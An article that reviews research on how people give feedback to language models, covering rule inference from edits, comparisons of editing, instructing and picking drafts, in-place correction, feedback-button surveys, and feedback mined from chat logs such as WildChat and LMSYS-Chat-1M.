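Rewriting was the least popular way to make a rule in ConstitutionMaker, but some edits take much less effort. In *Maru* (2026), 12 people used a system that displays a model's answers as maps, tables or timelines. They could drag, delete or regroup items, and the system inferred rules from these actions. Of the 838 rules that came from users, 76% began with these actions and only 3% with edits to the list of rules.

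With the rules, participants approved 61% of the displays in the second half of a session, compared with 33% for a version that received the same actions as a plain log. They also accepted 88 of the 94 inferred rules on which they gave feedback. As with the suggested reasons in ConstitutionMaker, accepting a rule doesn't prove that it was the reason for the action.

Edits to prose are harder to interpret. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had a model infer style preferences from edits to summaries and apply them to later ones. Simulated users benefited after a single edit, but 30 real people got no clear benefit. One method seemed to improve for the eight people who used it, but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because those participants mostly just cut sentences.

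The inferred preferences often described a change without explaining it. For example, the model correctly wrote that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter because the description didn't include a length. The preferences also included little about which parts people had removed or why. ConstitutionMaker's users could at least see and correct such a rule.

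If nobody corrects a wrong rule, later edits may appear to confirm it. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example with a simulated user who wants summaries for young children. The system wrongly infers that the user prefers a question-and-answer format and writes the next summary that way. The user simplifies the language but leaves the format alone, so the edited text seems to support the wrong inference.

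### Vague, narrow and conflicting rules

With the simpler version of ConstitutionMaker, people often wrote rules that were too vague to have any effect. One participant wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" but meant that the chatbot should ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals.

ConstitutionMaker occasionally caused the opposite problem. In one case, praise made a vacation chatbot worse. The chatbot was already asking useful questions when a participant praised it for asking about the budget. The resulting rule required it to ask about the budget before suggesting vacations, and from then on it asked about nothing else.

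The rules conflicted in both versions because people wrote them in response to single replies. One participant wanted more hotels and told the chatbot to give at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decisive answer and told it to give only one. The chatbot alternated between the two.

People can fix some of these faults after they see a rule in use. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 experienced programmers attach notes to places where a coding agent had applied their rules. A model then proposed more precise rules, which the programmers could accept, edit or reject. In one case, an agent applying a rule against exposing personal information had also removed customer ID codes, so the programmer added a list of what counted as personal.

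The programmers reused 56 rules in a second task. They had revised 13 of these because the agent had applied them incorrectly, and the agent then applied 12 of the 13 correctly. Nobody tried the second task with the old wording, so some of those rules might have worked without the revision. Five of the 12 programmers reported a higher mental load from the amount of text and from switching between windows. So the lower mental demand that Petridis and colleagues found may not last once people also have to check and maintain their rules.

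Maintenance becomes harder as rules accumulate. In *Maru*, the average number of active rules rose from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last, partly because the system added its own. Rules also carried over into tasks where they made no sense. After one participant moved from comparing living costs to searching for research labs, the system kept grouping the results under "Housing". The two participants with the most rules, almost 200 each, approved the smallest shares of their displays.

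## User studies of selecting, instructing and editing to reach a finished text

People who used ConstitutionMaker wrote rules for future conversations, whereas the user with the late delivery wants one email now and gives feedback only to make it ready to send. Researchers have timed people doing this kind of task, asked them how tiring it was and had others judge the resulting texts.

### Four ways to write a headline

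In *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023) report a July 2022 study that compared four ways of writing news headlines. They hired 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing, split them into groups of ten, and gave everyone the same 20 articles. One group wrote headlines by hand. Another picked from three headlines written by a language model. A third group chose keywords for the headline to emphasize, then picked from three headlines that the model wrote around them. The last group did the same but could also edit the headline they picked.

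Another 20 freelancers ranked six headlines for each article from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), judging taste, attractiveness, clarity and accuracy together. The six were the published headline, one that the model had written without human help, and one from each of the four groups.

| Method | Mean rank | Time creating each headline | Time including reading the article | Difficulty (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
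| By hand | 3.8 | 112 s | 198 s | 30.9 |
| Picking | 3.7 | 32 s | 168 s | 25.0 |
| Keywords and picking | 3.4 | 42 s | 142 s | 19.7 |
| Keywords, picking and editing | 3.4 | 98 s | 166 s | 20.3 |
| Published headline | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| Model alone | 3.2 | – | – | – |

Picking a headline was much faster than typing one, but the groups didn't differ significantly in total time or in how difficult they found the task. The group that only picked spent 136 seconds per article on the initial reading, compared with 68 for the group that edited. The article stayed on the screen throughout, so people who typed may have read some of it while they worked on the headline.

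### Why picking and editing didn't help

Headlines that people picked from three model-written options ranked worse on average than headlines the model produced unaided (mean rank 3.7 versus 3.2), although choosing the best of three should improve the result.

This gap is smaller than it looks. Based on the rankings, a random unaided headline would place above a random picked one 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The comparison also depends on only 20 unaided headlines, one per article, against 200 picked ones. A few unusually good headlines could have shifted the unaided average, and the significance test doesn't account for this because it treats every ranking as independent.

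The participants who picked headlines may also have had different priorities from the evaluators. For an article about soldiers who had missed a vaccination deadline, one participant picked a headline about a recruiting crisis "amid vaccination deadline". An evaluator ranked it third because it left out "Covid", a word that helps people find the article through search engines. The evaluator ranked the unaided headline first, which was almost identical but included "Covid".

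Editing didn't improve the mean rank, although it added 56 seconds per headline. Participants edited only 8.5 of their 20 headlines on average, and most changes were small. For example, one person replaced "ruining the environment" with "contributing to climate change". The new wording is more measured but arguably less attractive, and the evaluators had to combine both qualities in one rank. People who could edit felt no more able to influence the headlines than people who only chose keywords and picked a headline (3.9 out of 5 in both groups).

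Ding and colleagues added one form of control at a time, so everyone who edited had first chosen keywords and picked a headline. The experiment therefore estimates only what editing adds for someone who has already steered the model and rejected two alternatives, not whether editing is better than picking. Choosing keywords brought the clearest benefit. It improved the mean rank from 3.7 to 3.4 and took ten extra seconds per headline, though this comparison is between two groups of only ten people.

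The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was also far weaker than today's models. Ding and colleagues expect editing to matter more when a model's drafts are poor. By that reasoning, drafts from better models should have fewer general flaws to fix, but they can still miss some of what a particular user wants.

### Edits for personal style

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. The 81 participants supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote drafts, and the participants edited the drafts to sound like themselves. The participants also wrote other pieces without AI. The study then compared the styles using a model trained to recognize authors.

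Editing moved the drafts more towards each participant's own style than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the text sound more human. An evaluator who ranks texts by general quality couldn't notice this difference.

Even after editing, the drafts remained much closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own. Yet the participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style just as well as the pieces they had written alone. They seem to have stopped editing once the text was acceptable, well before it matched their own style. If a developer used these edited texts as demonstrations of the users' styles, the model would mostly learn its own style, as with the partial edits in the theory section.

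### Editing a draft or telling the model to edit it

A user who dislikes a draft can also tell the model what to change. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared this with editing by hand. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and for the rest told GPT-4o how to revise a draft that they couldn't edit themselves. Three doctors answered each question, each using a different method.

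| | Writing from scratch | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time if the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average time if the doctor didn't (calculated) | – | 21 s | 25 s |

The times in the last row, calculated from the other figures, suggest that reading and accepting a draft took about 40% as long as writing an answer. Editing saved time because doctors accepted most drafts unchanged. When they did edit, they took about as long as when they wrote from scratch, and when they gave instructions, they took much longer. The drafts they changed may have been for harder questions, so these comparisons are only approximate.

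Giving instructions was slow partly because one was rarely enough. Doctors gave an average of 2.6 instructions per changed answer, and as many as seven. The drafts were long and made several points, each of which might need its own correction. Doctors also had to check the new version after each instruction, although the system highlighted additions and deletions. One doctor described having to think about what to ask for "and whether that instruction worked or not".

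Yet on NASA-TLX, the doctors rated instructing as the least mentally and physically demanding method. They may have disliked typing more than waiting and checking. The ratings also cover whole sessions, in which the doctors accepted most drafts without giving instructions.

Other doctors, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, rated the edited and instructed answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. These ratings are weak evidence about the effects of editing or instructing, because most of these answers were GPT-4o's unchanged drafts. The drafts were also much more detailed. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for edited answers and 352 for instructed ones.

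Some unchanged drafts contained advice that the doctor wouldn't have given. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week. The doctor would have said two weeks but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". A developer who treats unedited drafts as free of faults would wrongly conclude that this doctor recommends waiting one week.

### Correcting an answer in place

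In ordinary chat, the model responds to a message such as "step two is wrong" by writing a whole new answer while the old one remains in its input. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, first posted October 2025) describes three ways this can fail. The model may ignore the correction, break something that was right, or make the correction and then introduce a new error.

The proposed method combines editing and generation. The user corrects the faulty passage directly and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues from there. Suppose step two of a six-step calculation contains the error 7 × 8 = 54. The user changes 54 to 56 and deletes steps three to six, and the model rewrites them from a text that no longer contains the wrong number. The method resembles the token correction that annotators used in *onPanda*, but the user can rewrite a whole passage and keep later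 text that doesn't depend on it.

Choi and colleagues first tested this without people. GPT-5-mini, which had the correct solution, identified the first serious mistake in an answer and suggested how to fix it without revealing the final result. The researchers either sent this comment as a message or had GPT-5-mini use it to edit the answer. They did this for nine rounds with three small models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with four to eight billion weights each.

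In-place edits led to more correct answers from all three models on mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science questions. They also used 79.1% fewer tokens in total, because the model didn't have to reprocess the whole conversation or regenerate the parts that were already right.

An edit does two things at once. It shows the model where the mistake is, and it removes the mistake from the model's input. To separate these effects, the researchers added a control in which messages pointed to the specific place that needed correcting, while the old answer stayed in the conversation. Qwen's final accuracy on GPQA, a set of 126 difficult science questions, was as follows:

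| Feedback | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.46 |
| Messages that locate the mistake | 0.61 |
| In-place edits | 0.69 |

About two thirds of the advantage over ordinary messages therefore came from locating the mistake. A chat program that let users highlight a passage and comment on it might provide much of the benefit without requiring them to write a correction. The remaining eight percentage points, or about ten questions, came from removing the mistake and from the model keeping the earlier part of its answer instead of rewriting it.

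In tests on logic puzzles, the models kept most of the cells they had filled in correctly as conversations grew longer, but they followed less of the new feedback. They also became less likely to fix mistakes that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Choi and colleagues suspect that the models were copying their earlier answers, which preserves mistakes as well as correct cells.

### Limits of the simulated tests

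The simulated user in the main test was unusually well informed because it had the solution, and its hints accounted for most of the improvement. In another test, the feedback identified the mistake but not how to fix it, and Qwen's final accuracy on GPQA rose from 0.10 before any feedback to only 0.16 with messages and 0.23 with in-place edits. Someone who can tell that a step looks wrong but can't correct it should expect a much smaller benefit.

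The advantage of in-place edits over messages also shrank with larger models. After four rounds of feedback on GPQA, edits led by 11 to 24 percentage points for the three small models, 7 points for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On one set of logic puzzles, the larger Llama model did slightly better with messages. Larger models are better at following instructions, so the gain in accuracy may be small for today's strongest models.

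However, the simulated editor was imprecise. Another language model judged only 40.6% of its edits to mathematical answers fully appropriate. Many of the others applied only part of the feedback or deleted reasoning that was still valid. Choi and colleagues expect people to edit more precisely, which could increase the method's advantage in real use.

### Fifteen researchers revise summaries

Choi and colleagues then recruited 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper in English. The participants chose papers they knew well, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model summarized part of each one. Participants revised each summary in three ways: by sending messages, by editing in place, and by choosing between the two for each correction. The order of the three methods varied, and each session lasted 90 minutes.

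Participants rated each method from 1 to 10 on five points:

- their satisfaction with the final summary
- how well the model followed their feedback
- how well it preserved the parts they liked
- whether it also improved parts they hadn't mentioned
- how tiring the work was

In-place editing scored higher than messages on all five, with the largest gap on fatigue. The mixed method scored highest on everything.

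In interviews, participants said messages were useful when they knew the direction they wanted but not the wording, or when they wanted to reorganize the whole summary. In-place editing doesn't help much in those cases because the user has to supply the correction. It was more convenient for fixing a word or phrase, or for starting a sentence and letting the model finish it. Several participants therefore restructured the summary with messages first, then edited the details.

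In the late-delivery email, "make this friendlier" would be a good instruction from someone who can't think of a friendly opening. If the draft gives the wrong delivery date, correcting the date is easier than explaining the mistake.

Messages were tiring mainly because of what came after them. The model sometimes repeated a mistake that the participant had already corrected, changed passages they hadn't mentioned, or undid edits they had accepted. Since any part of the new summary could be different, they had to read all of it again. The time and effort of giving feedback therefore has two parts, which vary separately:

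| How the user changes the email | Effort of expressing the feedback | Effort of checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from three drafts | One click | Reading all three drafts before picking |
| Sends "make this friendlier" | A few words | Rereading the whole new email |
| Edits in place and lets the model continue | Writing the correction and deleting what depends on it | Reading everything the model writes after the correction |
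| Edits the whole email by hand | Typing every change | Rereading the changed passages |

A message to the model is easy to write, but the result can require a lot of checking. An in-place edit saves more checking when the fault is near the end of the text. If the user replaces "We regret to inform you" at the start of an email and the model rewrites the rest, they still have to reread almost the whole email, but if they correct only the last paragraph, they don't have to reread what comes before it. One participant noticed that sentences after an edit sometimes changed slightly, so even a small correction can require some rereading.

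The study gives little evidence that the mixed method produces better summaries. Only the participants judged the results, and the researchers compared ratings of fatigue, not the time people took. The mixed method also included both of the others, so its only likely disadvantage was having to choose between them, and participants described that as a small burden.

They may also have been less consistent about when they used each form than they reported, as with the translation students who chose between marking and correcting.

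### Spoken feedback for robots

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared feedback in words with choices, although the output was an assistive robot's movement instead of text. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. They expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. They did this by filling in a questionnaire, by choosing between pairs of settings, and by saying or typing what they thought.

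The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and spoken or written feedback took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. A full set of choices would have required 153 comparisons, but participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken almost two hours. Spoken or written feedback took about as long as eight or nine choices and had lower workload scores than choices on every NASA-TLX scale.

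Choosing was demanding in this study because participants had to compare every possible pair of settings. Asking users only about the most informative pairs would require fewer choices, although Shankar and colleagues argue that this would still be too tiring for them. The study is better evidence against exhaustive comparisons than against a single choice between two emails.

The study also measured only the effort of expressing preferences. A language model later turned the spoken or written feedback into rules for the robot, which the participants reviewed separately. They mostly approved of the rules, but the 6 minutes and 16 seconds don't include this review. Nobody finished the choices, so the researchers couldn't compare the robot's resulting behavior across the methods. Spoken or written feedback was easier to give, but it may not have conveyed the participants' preferences more accurately.

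### Buttons and sliders for maps

In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied people who could both make changes directly and ask for them. The 18 participants, most of them data journalists, used three programs and had up to 30 minutes with each to reproduce a different map from *The Washington Post*. One program had buttons, menus and sliders, and another had the same controls plus a box for written requests. The third was GitHub Copilot running GPT-5, which wrote the map's code from written requests alone.

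| | Controls only | Controls and language | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | More than 30 min |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–20) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

When people could use either language or the controls, they made only 6.14% of their changes with language. Adding language to the controls didn't clearly affect workload or speed. Participants usually knew which control they needed, so describing the change would have been an extra step. They mostly used language when they wanted to repeat a long series of changes on another part of the map or couldn't find the right control. Some stopped using language after it failed once.

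Part of the reason was that written requests were harder to check. With the controls, people made one change at a time and immediately saw its effect. A written request could change several things at once, and participants had to find out which. One participant asked the model to color a map by the Democrats' lead in each area. It used the total number of votes instead, but the result looked plausible and the participant didn't notice. Another described weighing the time a request would save against the time needed to verify the result.

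Copilot also had the same problem that people revising summaries had complained about. One participant had nearly finished a map in which each symbol's size showed a power plant's capacity. When they asked for the symbols to have different colors, Copilot added them but made all the symbols the same size.

These results may not carry over to writing. Map software has a control for almost every common change, but most writing software has no control for how stiff the prose sounds, so the closest equivalent is editing the words. All the participants had used mapping or graphics software before, while only 11 had used a language model for programming. The comparison with Copilot also partly reflects the difference between a specialized mapping tool and a general programming assistant.

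The poor completion rate for language alone is already out of date. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same three tasks to Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, running Opus 4.8. It finished two without help, in about 7 and 12 minutes. In the third, its screenshots didn't show the map properly, so it missed mistakes in two map layers. One of the researchers, who knew the data, spotted them and guided it to a correct map with two more messages.

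## Interviews and surveys: why users give little feedback

Participants in user studies give feedback because they have agreed to finish a task. In ordinary use, someone who dislikes an answer can ignore it, start again or write the text themselves without giving feedback. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed users to find out why they do this.

### Reasons for giving up

For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what goes wrong when they use chatbots and how they respond. Eleven worked or studied at technology companies and universities and used chatbots for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler tasks, such as answering factual questions.

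The study starts from an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only 3.89% of them. Feedback looks far more common if one leaves out conversations that end after a single answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports it in 454 of the first 1,000 longer conversations in one collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. The interviews help to explain why some users stop after one answer, and why many reactions are as brief as "try again".

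The most common complaint, from 10 of the 16, was that the chatbot lost track of what they wanted. Most of the experienced users responded by repeating or rephrasing the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another chatbot or finished the work by hand. One stopped giving feedback once the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Another said that if a type of task had taken seven prompts before, "I probably won't even try anymore". Giving up can be sensible, since the eye doctors in *Editing with AI* took much longer when they instructed the model to change a draft than when they edited it themselves.

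Other people gave no feedback for different reasons. Several inexperienced users didn't know that they could correct a chatbot, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for corrections. Some experienced users knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it, the same difficulty people had when writing rules. One held back because they were still learning about the subject from the chatbot's answers.

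Sharma and colleagues group these problems into four barriers, each with a part played by the chatbot and a part played by the user. They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program with aids for each barrier:

| Barrier | The chatbot | The user | Aids in FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Restarts or gives up | Comments attached to highlighted passages; undo and redo |
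| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking | Explanations of how the model used the feedback; versions side by side |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Can't put the problem into words | A panel where the model asks questions; advice on a message before the user sends it |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Says too little | Ready-made instructions that the user can edit |

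Sharma and colleagues sorted the interview answers using the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as necessary. The number four therefore comes from Grice rather than from the interviews. The scheme suits conversations that go wrong better than it suits people who never thought of giving feedback, and none of the aids is mainly for those people.

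### Better feedback for more effort

Twenty people then wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each. They chose from three tasks, such as applying for a $50,000 grant to improve their neighborhood. The texts depended on the writers' own experiences, so the model couldn't do well without their input. One coder assessed the feedback messages, and a second checked a fifth of them.

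| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that is clear | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Participants' rating of their productivity (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Participants' rating of the finished text (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The differences in clarity and in the two ratings are not statistically significant. Even with the aids, people sent messages like "Need one more version". The aids seem to have helped most with pointing to specific text. In the late-delivery email, a user could highlight "We regret to inform you" and write "too stiff" next to it, without describing which sentence they meant.

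The increase in length is harder to interpret because FeedbackGPT adds each highlighted passage to the user's message along with the comment, so some of the extra characters may be the model's own words. Sharma and colleagues also describe the feedback as more frequent, but they report the length of the messages, not how many messages people sent.

Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of finding the right feedback was still on them. One described "more cognitive load" from working with comments, but also felt more productive and in control. According to Sharma and colleagues, many participants accepted this trade-off because working with FeedbackGPT felt more like working with a person. The evidence for the added load comes from interviews, since the study didn't use a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX. Participants agreed, at 3.69 out of 5, that feedback was easier to give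 with FeedbackGPT. Feedback could be easier to give and still add to the load if each comment takes less effort but people write more of them.

It is unclear what users gain in return. They didn't rate their texts any higher, and nobody else judged the texts. Developers might gain more, because highlights with comments resemble the markings that CH-Wang and colleagues turned into training data, but nobody has trained a model on FeedbackGPT's data to test this.

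Most interviewees had complained about chatbots losing track of the goal, but in the test, the coders saw this in only 1.5% of turns with ChatGPT. They saw hard-to-verify claims in 54%. Twenty minutes may be too short for a chatbot to lose track of the goal, and people asked about breakdowns may also recall the most annoying ones rather than the most frequent.

### Five ways of working, as people imagined them in 2022

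Interviews from before ChatGPT's release suggest that people also give little feedback because they hesitate to contradict the machine. Cheng and colleagues had 16 American freelancers summarize six texts on their own, then try mock-ups of the five kinds of interaction the researchers had identified in their review. The freelancers discussed how efficient each was, how much control they had over the result and how much they trusted the system.

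| Interaction | Efficiency | Control | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the model, for example with sliders for length and style | Saves thinking and typing | Good at first, but no way to change the result | Trying out settings makes the system easier to understand |
| Choosing one of three summaries | Very little work | No influence on the options | Unclear how the model decided what to include |
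| Post-editing a draft | Faster for some, as slow as writing for others | Freedom to change anything | People want to see which parts of the source the draft used |
| Interactive editing, where the model updates the text after an edit | Every update is more text to check | One changed word might alter everything else | People want to know the reasons for updates |
| Writing with the model's suggestions | Tedious and distracting | High, except over when suggestions appear | People want to know the reasons for suggestions |

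One participant described an AI summary as an "authority" that most people would go along with. Another felt that heavy editing meant "pivoting against the AI" and wondered whether to question its judgment of what was important. Several expected to have particular trouble judging summaries of unfamiliar subjects. Users may therefore leave some drafts unedited because they lack confidence.

Choosing had a similar weakness. A participant who would have been very careful about wording in their own summary was not "super mentally invested" when choosing from three summaries. People may choose quickly partly because they think less about the choice, which would make their choices less informative about details.

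How much control people wanted depended on the stakes. One person wanted more control for government bills than for Reddit posts, and most wanted at least to proofread the result. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend letting people edit the final text however they produced it.

Some of these expectations fit poorly with later experiments. The freelancers thought choosing would save a lot of time, but the people who picked headlines for Ding and colleagues were not significantly faster overall than those who wrote their own. Many freelancers were also wary of interactive editing, but the 15 researchers who tried a version of it for Choi and colleagues found it less tiring than sending messages. The tasks were different, so the experiments don't prove the freelancers wrong, but an hour and a half with mock-ups is a weak basis for predicting how tiring a tool will be in daily use.

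### What feedback buttons invite

Most users see requests for feedback as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about this design in May 2023. At the time, clicking a thumb opened a text box with checkboxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. When a user requested a second answer, ChatGPT also asked whether it was better or worse than the first.

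Of the respondents, 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and 63% had compared a second answer with the first, but only 29% had written a comment. Almost everyone who had used these features found them easy. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design encourages simple, frequent feedback from individuals about how well the model performs. It discourages feedback from groups and discussion between users, and users can't revise a rating after sending it. It also excludes people who are affected by ChatGPT but don't use it.

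Users who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe problems with their own use, report faults or suggest features. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design, but they had no other design to compare it with. One of the checkboxes did concern harm, and users may run into wrong answers more often than harmful ones.

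Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay. They asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it using a prototype. People who imagined getting an unhelpful answer readily clicked thumbs down. When the problem seemed more serious, such as potential harm, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. A developer who relies on thumbs may therefore hear too little about the worst outputs.

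Participants also disagreed about what a thumbs up or thumbs down applied to. Even when the buttons were below a single generated item, some thought a rating applied to that item and others thought it applied to the whole feature. If developers treat every thumbs down as a rating of one answer, some of their training labels will be wrong.

Frik and colleagues also reviewed 40 products with AI features, 8 of which had no way to give feedback. The forms in the others often didn't explain how users would benefit, and some contained options that few people would understand, such as "overactive refusal". Better wording could fix these faults, but it is harder to persuade users that someone will read their feedback, which several of the 13 participants doubted.

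Such doubts barely appear in the ChatGPT survey. It asked 78 people who hadn't used the feedback features why not:

| Main reason | People |
|---|---|
| Didn't know about the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so saw no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but didn't believe feedback would help | 1 |

Each person gave only one reason, so the survey could have missed doubts among people whose main reason was a lack of time. The table also shows that people stay silent for different reasons, since about a fifth of those who did so were content. Among the 152 people who had written comments, only 29% agreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing them, and nearly half had no opinion.

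### What people say and what they do

Of the survey respondents who had clicked the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Measured rates are much lower. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated 0.6% of turns. Only 2% of conversations, about 120, contained a rating, so at least two thirds of the developers never gave one.

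The comparison isn't exact. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for people who had given feedback, recruited partly through forums for ChatGPT enthusiasts, and caution that their sample doesn't represent any wider group. Rates also differ between products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users of a public chatbot Meta released in 2022 gave at least one thumbs up or down, and that 19% of conversations contained one. People trying out a new chatbot may be more willing to rate it than programmers in the middle of their work. Nam and colleagues think the rate at Google was low because developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work, which is plausible, but they didn't ask the developers.

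Stated intentions are no more reliable. In the ChatGPT survey, 79% said they were likely to give feedback in the future, but saying so didn't commit them to doing it. Frik and colleagues learned more by asking both whether the option to attach a screenshot to a complaint would be useful and whether participants would use it. Most thought it could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't use it. The translation students who preferred correcting but mostly chose marking showed a similar gap between liking a form of feedback and using it.

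Measured ratings don't represent all users either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, cautions that people who click thumbs are a self-selected group and that the exchanges they rate may not be typical. This bias can be stronger in interviews and experiments. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their demanding writing test favored people willing to volunteer for it and finish. These people are probably not the ones who give up on a chatbot after two bad answers.

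## Chat logs: criticism in users' follow-up messages

Users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down may still type "no, it's one week late, not two", because they want a better answer. Chat logs collect these messages without anyone asking for them, whereas annotators are paid to write critiques. Most research on such messages uses two public collections of about a million conversations each. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people mainly go to test models, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd requests.

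### Five kinds of follow-up

For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, one of the researchers read the first 300 longer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total. The examples in the table are about the late-delivery email.

| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
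| Rephrasing | "I meant a short, friendly email about the delay" | 37 |
| Correction | "No, it's one week late, not two" | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure it's only a week?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

When a user corrects an answer, the message contains the fix, whereas a complaint alone shows only that something needs fixing. A request for clarification suggests that the answer was roughly right but incomplete. Rephrasing is recognizable only in context, because the user asks again without mentioning the answer. If the model's next answer is better, the two answers can form a preference pair.

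### How common feedback is

Three groups of researchers looked for feedback in WildChat, and each defined it differently. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for a revision. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages, and also counted as feedback messages that only refined or repeated an earlier request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every follow-up in 34 conversations by hand.

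| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Conversations with at least one follow-up | 12.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages in 34 conversations | 92% |

Long conversations explain part of the spread. Almost half of the follow-ups that Liu and colleagues labeled were a user's fifth message or later, and 85 of those 86 messages contained feedback. A few persistent users can therefore write much of the criticism in a log.

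A million conversations are too many for people to read, so developers need a model to find the feedback, and the models in these studies often made mistakes. The model used for *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* flagged 134 passages in the hand-labeled conversations, but only 58 were correct. With a better prompt from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini still found only 36% of the feedback when it had to label every message, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better, but some cases are unclear even to people. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labeled this as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question.

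Praise made up only 1.25% of the messages that Jin and colleagues sorted, probably because thanking a chatbot does less for the user than correcting it. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused, so training on praised answers would also reward this behavior.

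Feedback can easily get too much credit for improving a model, as an early result in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* shows. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on about 8,400 praised answers beat its untrained version 78% of the time, but a model trained on the same number of random answers from the logs won 75% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to answer like a chatbot.

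### The case that feedback is too noisy

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one based on only the original request and the other also on the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the answers, given either the complaint or only the original request.

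| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, not shown | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer from scratch beats the old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| New answer using the complaint beats the old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| New answer using the complaint beats the one from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

A stronger model could usually improve on the old answer without being given the user's complaint. Answers that used the complaint scored no better than answers written from scratch when the reward model was also given the complaint, and far worse when it wasn't.

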